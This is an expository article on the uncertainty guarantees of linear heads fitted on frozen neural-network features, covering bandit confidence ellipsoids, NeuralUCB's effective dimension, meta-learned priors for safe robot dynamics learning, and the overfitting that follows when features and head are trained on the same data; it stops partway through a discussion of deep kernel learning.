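# Linear models on frozen neural features: what guarantees they give and when those guarantees hold

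## What does it mean to put a linear model on a neural network's features?

A neural network that predicts a number usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input x, such as an image, a paragraph or a robot's joint angles, into a vector of d numbers called *features*. The function φ that maps x to this vector is the *feature map*. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. These d weights form a vector θ, called the *head*, so the network's prediction is the inner product θᵀφ(x).

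Statisticians understand the uncertainty of linear models far better than that of deep networks. The split into φ and θ helps because the network's weights can be frozen so that only the head learns from new data. The learning problem then has d unknowns, perhaps a few dozen, even if the network has a billion weights and there are infinitely many possible inputs. For a linear model of that size, we can use the data to compute a *confidence set*, which contains the true head with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, whatever the true head is. This set gives an error bar for every prediction. Methods that learn features with a network and model uncertainty only in the head are called *neural-linear*.

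The simplest use of such error bars is in a contextual bandit, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of K actions, each described by a vector, and observes a noisy reward for that action only. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action, and it can keep regret low only by sometimes trying actions whose rewards it cannot yet predict. In a Markov decision process, the action also changes the state of the world, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, so a good choice has to weigh the immediate reward against the states it leads to. A learned dynamics model is fitted to recorded motion and predicts a machine's next state from its current state and a control command. A controller can use it to simulate plans, and the error bars show which plans depend on uncertain predictions. The head predicts a reward in a bandit, a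 long-run value in a Markov decision process, and a quantity such as a joint's next position in a dynamics model, but the algebra is the same.

### Fitting the head

Suppose t observations have come in, and each outcome yᵢ equals θ*ᵀφ(xᵢ) plus noise, where θ* is the unknown true head. *Ridge regression* picks the head that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², with λ > 0. The answer has a closed form:

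θ̂ = A⁻¹ Σ φ(xᵢ)yᵢ, where A = λI + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero and keeps it well defined when there are fewer than d observations. The d × d matrix A records which directions in feature space the data have covered so far. The length of a new input's feature vector in the norm defined by A⁻¹, √(φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x)), measures how well the data cover that input. This length is smaller when more of the earlier feature vectors pointed in the same direction.

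The ridge estimate θ̂ is also the posterior mean of θ when the coordinates of θ have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance σ²/λ, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The posterior is Gaussian with covariance σ²A⁻¹. A region that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability is a *credible set*. For a single prediction, this is an interval that extends 1.96σ times the feature vector's length in A⁻¹ on either side of the estimate. It looks like a confidence interval, but it is only as accurate as the prior and the model.

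### The confidence ellipsoid

The standard confidence set for this problem comes from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which showed how to handle data that an algorithm collects by its own choices. The observations in such data are not independent, because each action depends on the rewards so far. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that several earlier authors made mistakes by overlooking this.

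Their theorem concerns feature vectors of bounded length (take the bound to be 1), a true head with ‖θ*‖ ≤ S, and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for all t at once, θ* lies in the ellipsoid of heads θ that satisfy (θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where

β ≤ σ√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + t/(λd))) + √λ S.

So the prediction θ̂ᵀφ(x) is within β√(φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x)) of the true value for all inputs x simultaneously. This bound is the half-width of the error bar.

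The first term of β accounts for noise, and the second for the ridge penalty's bias towards zero. Neither the number of weights in the network nor the number of possible states appears in the bound. A sharper form of the theorem replaces d log(1 + t/(λd)) with the logarithm of det(A)/det(λI). This ratio depends on the data and is smaller when the features lie mostly in a few directions.

To see how much d matters, suppose the feature vectors have length 1 and spread evenly over all d directions. Each direction then gets t/d observations, and A = (1 + t/d)I. Let σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, λ = S = 1 and t = 2,000.

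| | d = 20 | d = 50 | d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations per direction | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| β | 1.99 | 2.38 | 4.73 |
| Length of φ(x) in A⁻¹ | 0.100 | 0.156 | 0.707 |
| Half-width of the confidence interval | 0.20 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Half-width of the 95% credible interval | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.14 |

If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, an error bound of 0.20 is useful, but a bound of 3.3 is uninformative. Most of the increase comes from the length in A⁻¹, because the same 2,000 observations are spread over a hundred times as many directions. With 2,000 features, reducing the half-width to 0.20 would take about ten million observations.

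The Bayesian version is appealing because its intervals, shown in the bottom row, are ten times narrower at d = 20 and 24 times narrower at d = 2,000. But the credible interval concerns one input at one moment and depends on the prior, while the confidence set covers all inputs at all times and any θ* of length up to S. For example, let d = 2,000, and suppose the true head has length 1 and points along a direction that occurs exactly once in the data. The one relevant outcome is about 1. Ridge regression with λ = 1 effectively averages it with an imaginary outcome of 0 and predicts about 0.5. The credible interval then runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.64, which excludes the true value of 1. Shrinking this much would be right for someone who believed the prior, under which a coordinate of 1 is a ten-standard-deviation event, but here the prior is only a by-product of setting λ to 1. The confidence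 interval runs from about −2.8 to 3.8, which contains the truth but is too wide to be informative. Even at d = 20, where the same direction occurs a hundred times, the credible interval misses the truth about one time in six instead of one in twenty.

Algorithms without the guarantee often do better in practice. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (Lin, Yang and Mo, 2026) tests a bandit that decides which users of a job site should get a costly promotion, using real logged features and simulated outcomes. The variant that performed best used Thompson sampling, which draws a head at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Its regret was 498, against 620 for the strongest rival approach. The paper's regret theorem covers only action rules that meet a precise exploration requirement, which the Thompson variant is not guaranteed to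 meet.

### From the last layer to the whole network and back

Neural-linear methods began as a way to save computing time. Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to tune the settings of machine learning systems, where each trial requires training a model. The usual tool, a Gaussian process, gives good error bars, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of trials. Snoek and colleagues instead trained a network with three hidden layers of about 50 units each, then replaced its output layer with Bayesian linear regression. Computing time then grows only linearly with the number of trials, though with the cube of d, the number of features. They cite precursors from 2008, 2010 and 2014 that also treated only the last layer in a Bayesian way. They found that the error bars depended heavily on the network underneath.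 With the same regression on top, ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, could make the uncertainty so large that the search explored far too much, so they switched to the bounded tanh function.

Riquelme and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to bandits by running Thompson sampling on the last layer of a network, and Zahavy and Mannor (2019) added a version with limited memory. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) notes that these methods worked well in experiments but had no regret guarantee. The paper's own algorithm, NeuralUCB, gets a guarantee by using all the layers instead of only the last.

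NeuralUCB uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to all p of its weights as the feature vector. The idea behind this is that a very wide network, while it stays near its initial weights, behaves almost like a linear model with those gradients as features. NeuralUCB builds a matrix from the gradients in the same way as A, adds an error bar to the network's prediction for each action, and plays the action with the highest total. This is the ellipsoid again, with p in the role of d. But p is far larger than the number of rounds, and Zhou and colleagues say themselves that the plain linear bound would then be vacuous. So they replace p with an *effective dimension*:

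d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

Here T is the number of rounds, K is the number of actions, and H is the matrix of similarities between all TK action vectors. Similarity is measured by the neural tangent kernel, which is defined by the network's gradients. If a few directions account for nearly all of H, then d̃ is small, however many weights the network has. In several special cases, d̃ grows only with the logarithm of T. The regret bound is of order d̃√T, compared with d√T for linear bandits.

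Unfortunately d̃ need not be small. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, noted that it can grow in proportion to TK, and blamed exploration over the whole space of weights. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, made the point exact. The analysis of NeuralUCB assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0, which means roughly that no action vector is redundant given the others. From this assumption alone,

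d̃ ≥ TK · log(1 + λ₀/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

With 2,000 rounds, ten actions, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, d̃ is at least 192. The NeuralUCB bound replaces the linear bound's d log(1 + t/(λd)) with d̃ log(1 + TK/λ), which is then at least 1,906. In the worked example, the corresponding figure was 92 for 20 features and 1,386 for 2,000 features. The NeuralUCB bound is therefore worse than the linear bound for 2,000 features, which was already useless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can have regret above T, so a bound of order d̃√T is informative only if d̃ stays below about √T, which is 45 here.

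The same assumption also keeps the error bars wide. It implies that the length of a new action's gradient vector, measured in the inverse matrix, never falls below √(λ₀/λ), however long the algorithm runs. With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and S = 1 as before, the half-width is still above 0.76 after 2,000 rounds, even without the corrections for finite width. The theorem also requires hidden layers whose width grows at least as fast as T⁴K⁴, which is 1.6 × 10¹⁷ in this example, ignoring constants.

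λ₀ = 0.1 is too harsh when the inputs have few dimensions, because thousands of action vectors must then crowd together, some become nearly redundant, and λ₀ shrinks towards zero. Even then, the regret bound can grow faster than linearly. According to *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), the best known upper bound on the information gain of the neural tangent kernel, which equals d̃ up to logarithmic factors, grows roughly as T^((D−1)/D) for inputs of dimension D. With D = 20 that is T^0.95, and the regret bound grows as T^1.45. A modified algorithm by Kassraie and Krause (2022) brings the bound back below linear growth for ReLU networks. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), on learning from comparisons between pairs of actions, obtains sublinear regret by assuming that d̃ grows more slowly than √T. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear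 Contextual Bandits* (2025) lists growth of d̃ at the rate √T or faster as a known issue for NeuralUCB and its Thompson sampling counterpart.

NeuralUCB was competitive in the benchmarks of Zhou and colleagues, and a vacuous regret bound does not make it a bad algorithm. Neural bandits can also have regret guarantees that don't involve d̃. Deb and colleagues, for example, prove regret of order √(KT) for a method that sets the probability of each action from the gaps between predicted scores. But that method never computes an error bar, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know how far off a particular prediction might be.

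A small head avoids the problem because its dimension is fixed at d. It also needs much less memory and computation. For a modest network of 10,000 weights, NeuralUCB needs a matrix with 100 million entries, whereas a linear model on 20 features needs one with 400. For this reason, Xu and colleagues returned to the last layer with Neural-LinUCB, an algorithm that keeps updating its features as it runs.

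### What the linear guarantee needs

Using the small head means that the theorem holds only if φ, θ and the noise meet all of its conditions.

The proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allows each feature vector to depend on earlier rounds, but not on the noise in its own outcome. A network trained on separate data and then frozen meets this condition. A network trained on the same outcomes as the head does not, because φ(xᵢ) then depends on the noise in yᵢ, and the proof relies on that noise averaging out. Snoek and colleagues trained their features and head on the same data, so their error bars would not qualify as confidence intervals even with a larger multiplier. Updating the network between rounds can meet the condition and still cause problems, because a single θ* would have to fit every version of the feature map.

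The second condition, *realizability*, is that some head reproduces the true function exactly on every input that can occur. It is the most demanding condition, and a low average error on held-out data does not establish it, because the average can be low even when the error on a rare input is large. If two inputs have the same features but different expected outcomes, every head predicts the same value for both, and more data will only shrink the ellipsoid around a wrong answer.

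The guarantee also requires the user to supply S, the bound on the length of θ*. S may have a natural meaning in a textbook linear model, but it has none in a network's last layer, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. A value of S therefore makes sense only together with a scale for the features. If S is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, but raising S widens the interval. In the example with 20 features, using S = 5 instead of 1 widens it from 0.20 to 0.60.

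The noise level σ, or an upper bound on it, must also be known. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always safe, because noise confined to an interval of length 1 meets the requirement with that value. In the same example, this choice gives a half-width of 0.59. For outcomes without limits, such as the forces on a robot arm in a collision, there may be no safe choice.

Recent papers still use the 2011 theorem and show what it takes to meet its conditions. *Quantum-Enhanced Neural Contextual Bandit Algorithms* (2026) applies it to whole-network gradients, after proving that a linear model in those gradients represents the reward exactly. Lin and colleagues describe a neural version of their promotion algorithm that learns its features on an independent offline sample, freezes them and updates only the head. In another version, they take gradients at the network's random starting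 point, which doesn't depend on the data. They assume a bound on the length of the true head and derive the noise level from limits on the outcomes. They also relax exact realizability to allow a known error ε, which adds a term to β that grows as √t. The gradient version also retrains the full network after every round and uses its output as the prediction. This step requires them to assume, without proof, that the network stays within a stated distance of the linear model.

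## What can be guaranteed when the features are fixed and sufficient?

A robot that picks up an unfamiliar payload has to learn how its motion has changed without hitting anything. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) built a controller for this problem around a linear head on frozen features. Their system is close to a best case because the features come from other systems' data, so they cannot depend on the noise in the new robot's data, and because the assumptions about what the features and the head must achieve are explicit. Lew and colleagues then extend the guarantee from the head to the robot's path.

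In their model, the next state is

x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u, ξ) + noise,

where x is the current state, u is the control command and h is a known but imperfect physical model. The unknown correction g depends on parameters ξ, such as the mass of the payload, which vary from run to run but stay fixed during a run. The noise has known limits and a known scale σ. The robot must reach a goal region without breaking any constraint on the way, and the probability that it fails must be at most δ.

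### Learning the features and the prior

Lew and colleagues learn the correction with ALPaCA, a method from *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, 2018). ALPaCA needs recordings from many related systems, for example simulated robots with different payloads. Offline, it repeats four steps:

1. Pick one recorded system and a random number t of its observations.
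2. Compute the Gaussian posterior over the head from those t observations and the current prior.
3. Predict later observations of the same system and score the predictions.
4. Adjust the network's weights, the prior's mean θ̄₀ and its precision matrix Λ₀ to improve the score.

The score for an outcome y is log s² + (y − θ̄ₜᵀφ)²/s², where θ̄ₜ is the posterior mean and s² = σ²(1 + φᵀΛₜ⁻¹φ) is the predicted variance. Lower scores are better. Error bars that are too wide raise the first term, and error bars that are too narrow raise the second, so training favours features that give good error bars after any number of observations.

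On the new robot, the network and the prior stay frozen, and each observation updates only the head:

Λₜ = Λ₀ + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ, θ̄ₜ = Λₜ⁻¹(Λ₀θ̄₀ + Σ φᵢyᵢ).

φᵢ is the feature vector of the i-th state and control, and yᵢ is the difference between the observed next state and the prediction of h. This is ridge regression with the matrix Λ₀ in place of λI, and it pulls the estimate towards θ̄₀ instead of zero. An update takes about d² operations. The state has n coordinates, each with its own head, and the formulas here describe one of them.

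Harrison and colleagues tested ALPaCA on sine waves with random amplitude and phase. One observation gave a good estimate of nearly the whole curve, and after five the error bars had almost vanished. When they trained the network in the ordinary way and attached the regression afterwards, the error bars also shrank, but around wrong predictions. Sine waves suit ALPaCA because each one in this test is an exact weighted sum of sin x and cos x, so two features are enough. A second test used functions that jump between −1 and 1 at three random points. No finite list of features can reproduce all of those functions, but ALPaCA still did at least as well as a Gaussian process. Harrison and colleagues left open how many systems the offline phase needs and how badly it can overfit to them.

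### The two assumptions and the theorem

Lew and colleagues assume that every system ξ has some head θ*(ξ) that satisfies θ*(ξ)ᵀφ(x, u) = g(x, u, ξ) exactly at every allowed state and control (Assumption 2). This is realizability for a family of systems that share one feature map.

Assumption 3 concerns the prior. Let δ′ = δ/(2n), and let q be the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ′. For a random system, the true head must satisfy

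(θ* − θ̄₀)ᵀΛ₀(θ* − θ̄₀) ≤ σ²q

with probability at least 1 − δ′. If the prior were exactly right, the probability would be exactly 1 − δ′. A prior that is too wide also passes, while one that is too narrow fails.

Given both assumptions, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − 2δ′, the true head satisfies (θ* − θ̄ₜ)ᵀΛₜ(θ* − θ̄ₜ) ≤ βₜ² at all times t, where

βₜ = σ√(2 log(1/δ′) + log(det Λₜ / det Λ₀)) + σ√(q · λmax(Λ₀)/λmin(Λₜ)),

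and λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Adding up the risk over all n coordinates gives a total of δ.

The first term is the noise term from the bandit theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The second accounts for the error in the prior mean and replaces √λ S. The user no longer has to choose S, because the offline data provide the prior's ellipsoid as a bound.

In the main simulation described below, n = 6, d = 32 and δ = 0.1, so q is about 54. Before any online data arrive, the noise term is 3.1σ and the prior term is at least 7.4σ. The multiplier therefore starts at 10.5σ or more, compared with 1.96σ for a 95 percent credible interval.

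The eigenvalue ratio can make β far larger. At the start, it is the largest eigenvalue of Λ₀ divided by the smallest, and if it were 100, β would start at 77σ. But the ratio can be replaced by 1 whenever it is above 1, because new data can only add to Λₜ, so the error in the prior mean never has a larger effect than it did at the start. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem without the ratio in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*.

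Lew and colleagues instead limited the ratio during training, by adding a penalty to the offline score that keeps the prior and posterior covariances small. In simulation, robots trained with this penalty reached the goal sooner, and their success rate stayed above the required level. Part of this gain may have come from undoing the avoidable inflation. The penalty also makes Assumption 3 harder to meet, because that assumption needs a wide enough prior, so Lew and colleagues promise safety only if the penalised model still meets both assumptions. A second penalty is meant to make Assumption 2 easier to meet. It pushes the network's weight matrices towards orthogonality, so that the features differ more from one another and their combinations cover more functions.

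The theorem holds at all times at once, which matters for safety. A robot with an independent 1 percent chance of failure at each step has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 steps. A designer could divide the allowed risk among the steps only by knowing their number in advance, and nobody knows how long the exploration will take. The robot also uses its own data to decide when to stop exploring. A confidence set that is valid at all times remains valid whenever the robot decides to stop, and the total risk stays at δ however long the run lasts.

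However, the probability means something different here than in the bandit theorem, which holds for every true head of length up to S. Half of δ accounts for unlucky noise and the other half for unusual systems, because Assumption 3 holds only for most draws of ξ. If a payload puts the true head outside the prior's ellipsoid, the guarantee doesn't apply to that robot, however many times the run is repeated with the same payload.

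### From a set of heads to a safe plan

To plan a path, the controller has to work out where a planned sequence of controls could take the robot. Under those controls, each head in the confidence set, combined with each possible sequence of disturbances, gives one simulated path. The states these paths can occupy at step k form the *reachable set* for that step, and the reachable sets together form a tube. If the confidence set contains the true head, the robot's real path stays inside the tube.

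Each simulated path uses the same head throughout, because a physical property such as a payload's mass doesn't change between steps. Methods that assume a new worst case at each step don't account for this, and Lew and colleagues found them generally too conservative.

The controller, called SEELS, first looks for a sequence of controls whose tube avoids all obstacles, respects all limits and ends in the goal region. If it finds one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot explores by following a path whose tube is safe and ends in a known safe region, and which passes through states about which the current data provide little information. SEELS measures the information at each step as ½ log(1 + φᵀΛₜ⁻¹φ), summed over the coordinates. It then updates the heads with the new data and looks for a path to the goal again.

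Assumption 1 requires the robot to start in the safe region and to have a known simple controller that can keep it there for every possible payload and disturbance. Since every exploration path also ends in this region, the robot can always fall back on that controller. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a safe exploration plan exists in every phase, the robot breaks no constraint, and it reaches the goal if a safe path there eventually becomes available. The theorem doesn't show that exploration will make such a path available, and it sets no limit on how long this takes.

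In practice the tube is only approximate, because nobody can compute the reachable sets exactly for neural features. Instead, the controller draws heads and disturbances at random, simulates the resulting paths and takes the convex hull of the states at each step. A finite sample can miss the extremes, which makes the tube too narrow. The sampling method is provably correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so Theorem 2 applies to an idealised version of the controller that Lew and colleagues ran.

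### Simulations and hardware

In the main simulation, a robot carrying an unknown load glides on a plane. The total mass varies from 25 to 60 kg, and the centre of mass is up to 7.5 cm off along each axis. The features come from a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each figure in the table comes from 250 random problems, and a success means that the robot reached the goal, broke no constraint and always found a plan.

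| Controller | Required success | Success, low noise | Success, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| SEELS, δ = 0.2 | 80% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| SEELS, δ = 0.5 | 50% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| Random features, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Best estimate only, no exploration | – | 19.6% | 37.2% |

SEELS met the required success rate in every case, but only just with high noise and δ = 0.1, and the margin of error is 3.7 percentage points. At low noise, the success rate hardly depends on δ, whereas a larger δ would cause more failures if the confidence sets were responsible for them. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of these failures occurred because the sampling made the tubes too narrow. The experiment therefore tests the controller as a whole and provides less evidence about Theorem 1 alone.

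This robot is also an easy case for Assumption 2. In its equations of motion, the unknown part of each acceleration is a weighted sum of four quantities: the two thrust forces, the torque and the square of the angular velocity. Only the weights depend on the payload, so four well-chosen features would satisfy the assumption exactly. The network has 32 features with which to approximate them.

The random features, which are waves with random frequencies and need no network training, show what happens when Assumption 2 fails. Lew and colleagues used 128 of them and calibrated the prior so that Assumption 3 would hold. The success rate still fell to between 54 and 60 percent, which they attribute to substantial violations of Assumption 2. Robots using these features explored once on average, compared with more than twice for SEELS at the same δ. Their error bars had apparently become narrow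 enough to allow a path to the goal while the predictions were still wrong.

A second simulation used a three-joint arm with uncertain masses and 64 features per coordinate. Assumption 2 cannot hold exactly for this arm, because the masses enter through the inverse of the inertia matrix, and no finite set of features reproduces the resulting functions for every mass. Lew and colleagues report results for one light and one heavy arm. Both reached the goal without breaking a constraint, with β computed from the theorem rather than tuned by hand. A controller that ignored uncertainty in the masses failed.

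The hardware experiment used a robot of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table and whose thrusters each produce at most 0.4 newtons. In the run that Lew and colleagues describe in detail, the robot first explored with almost no thrust and learned the tilt of the table. After two more explorations with larger forces, it had learned enough about its inertia to reach the goal, and it violated no constraints throughout the run. A controller that planned using only the best estimate hit obstacles. Lew and colleagues report repeated success on several obstacle courses but give no success rate.

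Some hardware runs failed to reach the goal. In some of them, noisy measurements and differences between the simulator and the real robot made the heads adapt wrongly. In others, the planner found no solution or the gas tanks were too empty. The robot then kept exploring within its safe region. The emptying tanks also violate the theorem's assumption that the true head stays fixed, because they change the robot's mass during the run.

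### Can validation data confirm the assumptions?

Lew and colleagues write that predictive performance on a validation dataset can verify both assumptions before the robot runs. This is largely true for Assumption 3, because it is about a proportion of systems. In the main simulation, it has to hold for at least 99.2 percent of systems in each coordinate. About 360 held-out systems without an exception would support this with 95 percent confidence. The true heads cannot be observed, so someone would first have to estimate each one from plenty of data. The held-out systems must also come from the same distribution as the real ones, which a simulator cannot guarantee.

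Assumption 2, by contrast, has to hold at every state and control. If the error stays below some threshold at 3,000 random held-out points, we can be 95 percent confident that it exceeds the threshold at no more than 0.1 percent of such points. But the robot's planner picks states by optimisation, not at random, and that 0.1 percent may include the gap between two obstacles that the best path runs through.

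A check at sampled points extends to every point only if we know how fast g and the features can change between those points. Lew and colleagues make no smoothness assumption about g. Even with one, each payload would need its own check, and a grid with ten values for each of the robot's six state and three control variables has a billion points.

*Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (Yuan and Doan, 2024) derives a lower limit on coverage for a random new task and a random input, without assumptions about the form of the functions. The limit is calculated from the hit rate of the error bars on held-out tasks. With 100 tasks, 100 test points per task and no misses, the formula certifies coverage of 80 percent. With 1,000 such tasks, it certifies 93 percent. Unlimited test points per task would raise the 100-task figure only to 82 percent, because the number of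 tasks limits it. The inequality behind these figures is loose when there are no misses, and an exact count would give a better limit, but the coverage would still be an average over tasks and inputs. *Conformal prediction*, which sets the width of error bars from held-out errors, also aims at this kind of coverage. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines it with reachable sets for a neural dynamics model.

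In an appendix, Lew and colleagues relax Assumption 2 to allow an error of up to ε at every state and control. They prove that the confidence set for ordinary ridge regression remains valid if its radius includes an extra term, which can grow as √t. They leave finding ε and extending the result to Theorems 1 and 2 for future work. They justify setting ε to zero by pointing out that the experiments met the required success rates. The controller solved 233 of 250 problems in those experiments, which is good evidence that it solves about nine in ten problems from that simulator. This evidence does not depend on the theorem, and it does not extend to payloads or obstacle courses that the simulator never produces.

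### Later controllers with a linear head

Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that exploration ends, which Lew and colleagues did not. Their controller's model is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, and only its linear output layer learns online. Uncertainty in that layer doesn't affect the hidden state, so a given sequence of controls leads to a single predicted path. Only the outputs along that path need error bars, so the controller doesn't need the computationally demanding tube. It decides when to stop exploring by comparing the cost of a cautious plan with that of an optimistic one. They prove that, with high probability, the system stays safe, exploration ends in finite time and the final performance is close to that of a controller that knows the true system. In a simulated district heating system, production costs were comparable to those of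 such a controller.

These results make the strong assumption that the pre-trained network's hidden state follows the real system exactly under any sequence of controls, so that only the output layer is unknown. The user must also supply a bound on the initial output layer's error. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) instead treats the dynamics themselves as uncertain. Each exploration plan must be safe under every dynamics model that is still plausible, and it must be informative under at least one of them. Exploration stops when no safely reachable state has uncertainty above a set tolerance.

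Other controllers use a *control barrier function* instead of a tube. This function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At each step, the controller allows only actions that keep the function from falling too fast, so it needs to predict only one step ahead. In *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022) take the feature map as given and learn only the linear weights. They assume that the initial data determine the dynamics to within a small error at every state and control. With high probability, the robot then stays in the safe region or leaves it by at most an amount proportional to that error. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

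In *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) combine a barrier function with features and a prior from earlier tasks, under the same two assumptions as Lew and colleagues. Their model predicts only one number, the effect of the unknown dynamics on the barrier function. They prove that the system is safe with a chosen probability if the error bars use the multiplier from the theorem. In one simulation, a point had to move around an obstacle, and the network had learned 10 features from 20 earlier tasks. When the model could also learn during the run, the controller did almost as well as one given the exact dynamics.

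But Wang and colleagues call the proved multiplier "too conservative in practice" and use 1.96 instead. With 10 features and a 95 percent target, the theorem's multiplier is at least 6.7 before any data arrive, more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues also retune the prior mean on data from the current task, so Assumption 3 would have to hold for a prior that nobody has checked offline.

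## What goes wrong when the same data train the features and the head?

Lew and colleagues learned their features from other robots' data. Without such data, people usually train the features and the head on the same outcomes, which breaks a condition of the ellipsoid's proof. The proof requires the sum Σ φ(xᵢ)ηᵢ to stay small, where ηᵢ is the noise in the i-th outcome. Features trained on those outcomes can line up with the noise, so that the terms add up instead of cancelling.

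### A feature that memorises its labels

Suppose the true value is 0 at every input, and each outcome is +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin toss. A network has memorised ten of these outcomes in a single feature, so that φ(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Every other condition of the theorem holds: the head θ* = 0 reproduces the truth exactly, the feature vectors have length 1, and the noise meets the requirement with σ = 1. The sum of each feature value times its noise is 10, whereas for a feature chosen in advance it would typically be about 3 in size.

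Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives θ̂ = 10/11, so the model predicts 0.91 at a new input whose feature is 1. The residuals on the ten labels are only 0.09, so estimating σ from them gives 0.09 instead of 1. With that estimate of σ, and with S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.29 and misses the true value of 0. The 95 percent credible interval is narrower, from 0.86 to 0.96.

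With the correct σ, the interval for ten memorised labels runs from −0.27 to 2.08 and contains the true value. With 100 memorised labels, it runs from 0.57 to 1.41 and misses the true value even though σ is correct. The correct σ fixes the scale of the error bars, but the head is still wrong, and as long as the network can memorise the labels, more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Most networks fit only part of the noise, but the theorem assumes they fit none of it.

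### Two ways to get the theorem back

The simplest fix is to train the network on one part of the data and fit the head to the frozen features on the other. The theorem then holds if realizability holds for those features, provided the second part isn't also used to decide when to stop training or how many features to keep. If an algorithm chooses which data to collect, the network must be trained on the earlier rounds and the head fitted on the later ones, because the algorithm's later choices depend on the earlier noise.

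The other repair uses all the data to train both the features and the head, and relies on a *union bound*. The noise bound, and therefore the ellipsoid, must hold for every feature map that training could have produced. With N candidate maps, the bound for each may fail with probability at most δ/N, which adds 2 log N under the square root in β. The table shows the effect of both repairs on the earlier example with 20 features, 2,000 observations and σ = 0.1.

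| Source of the features | Half-width of the confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Separate data, with all 2,000 observations left for the head | 0.198 |
| 1,000 of the observations, with the other 1,000 for the head | 0.269 |
| A choice from 1,000 candidate maps, using all the data | 0.205 |
| Any setting of 10,000 sixteen-bit weights, using all the data | 4.8 |

Choosing among a thousand existing networks barely widens the interval, provided the list was complete before the outcomes came in. Training all the weights of even a small network makes the interval too wide to be useful. A finer count, which treats nearly identical maps as one, would lower the figure of 4.8, but the widening still tends to grow with the number of weights, a dependence the small head was supposed to remove. Theorems for reinforcement learning with unknown features contain a similar term, the logarithm of the size of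 the feature class.

Neither repair guarantees realizability. Even with the union bound, a linear head on the feature map that training selects must be able to represent the true function, and it isn't enough that another map on the list would allow this. With splitting, the network trains on only half the data, so it is less likely to find features that come close to meeting this requirement.

### Why the marginal likelihood didn't prevent overfitting

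A Bayesian training objective, the *marginal likelihood*, seemed to avoid both problems. It is the probability density that a model assigns to the observed outcomes after averaging over all the heads its prior allows. It averages over the head instead of fitting it, so one might expect less overfitting. *Deep kernel learning* uses this objective to train a network with a Gaussian process on top of its features. The Gaussian process treats the function's values at different inputs as correlated Gaussian variables, and a *kernel* computes their covariances from the feature vectors. If the kernel is an inner product, this is Bayesian linear regression on φ. The more common squared exponential kernel is equivalent to a linear model on infinitely many features computed from φ.

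The developers of deep kernel learning wrote that the marginal likelihood calibrates a model's complexity automatically, without regularisation or cross-validation. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, showed why this fails when the objective also trains a whole network. For N outcomes in a vector y, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

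−½ log det(K + σ²I) − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where K holds the covariances between the function's values at the training inputs. The first term penalises complexity and the second measures the fit to the data.

We can write K + σ²I as s²M, where s² is an overall scale that training also adjusts. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = yᵀM⁻¹y/N, and the data-fit term then equals −N/2 for every network. The terms that still depend on the network are −(N/2) log s² − ½ log det M. A poor fit still lowers the objective, because it raises s². But training can also improve the objective by lowering det M, which falls when inputs move together in feature space. For example, suppose there are two inputs and each diagonal entry of M is 1.01, including 0.01 of noise. Raising the correlation (the off-diagonal entry) from 0 to 1 cuts the determinant from 1.02 to 0.02, which alone adds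 about 2 to the log marginal likelihood.

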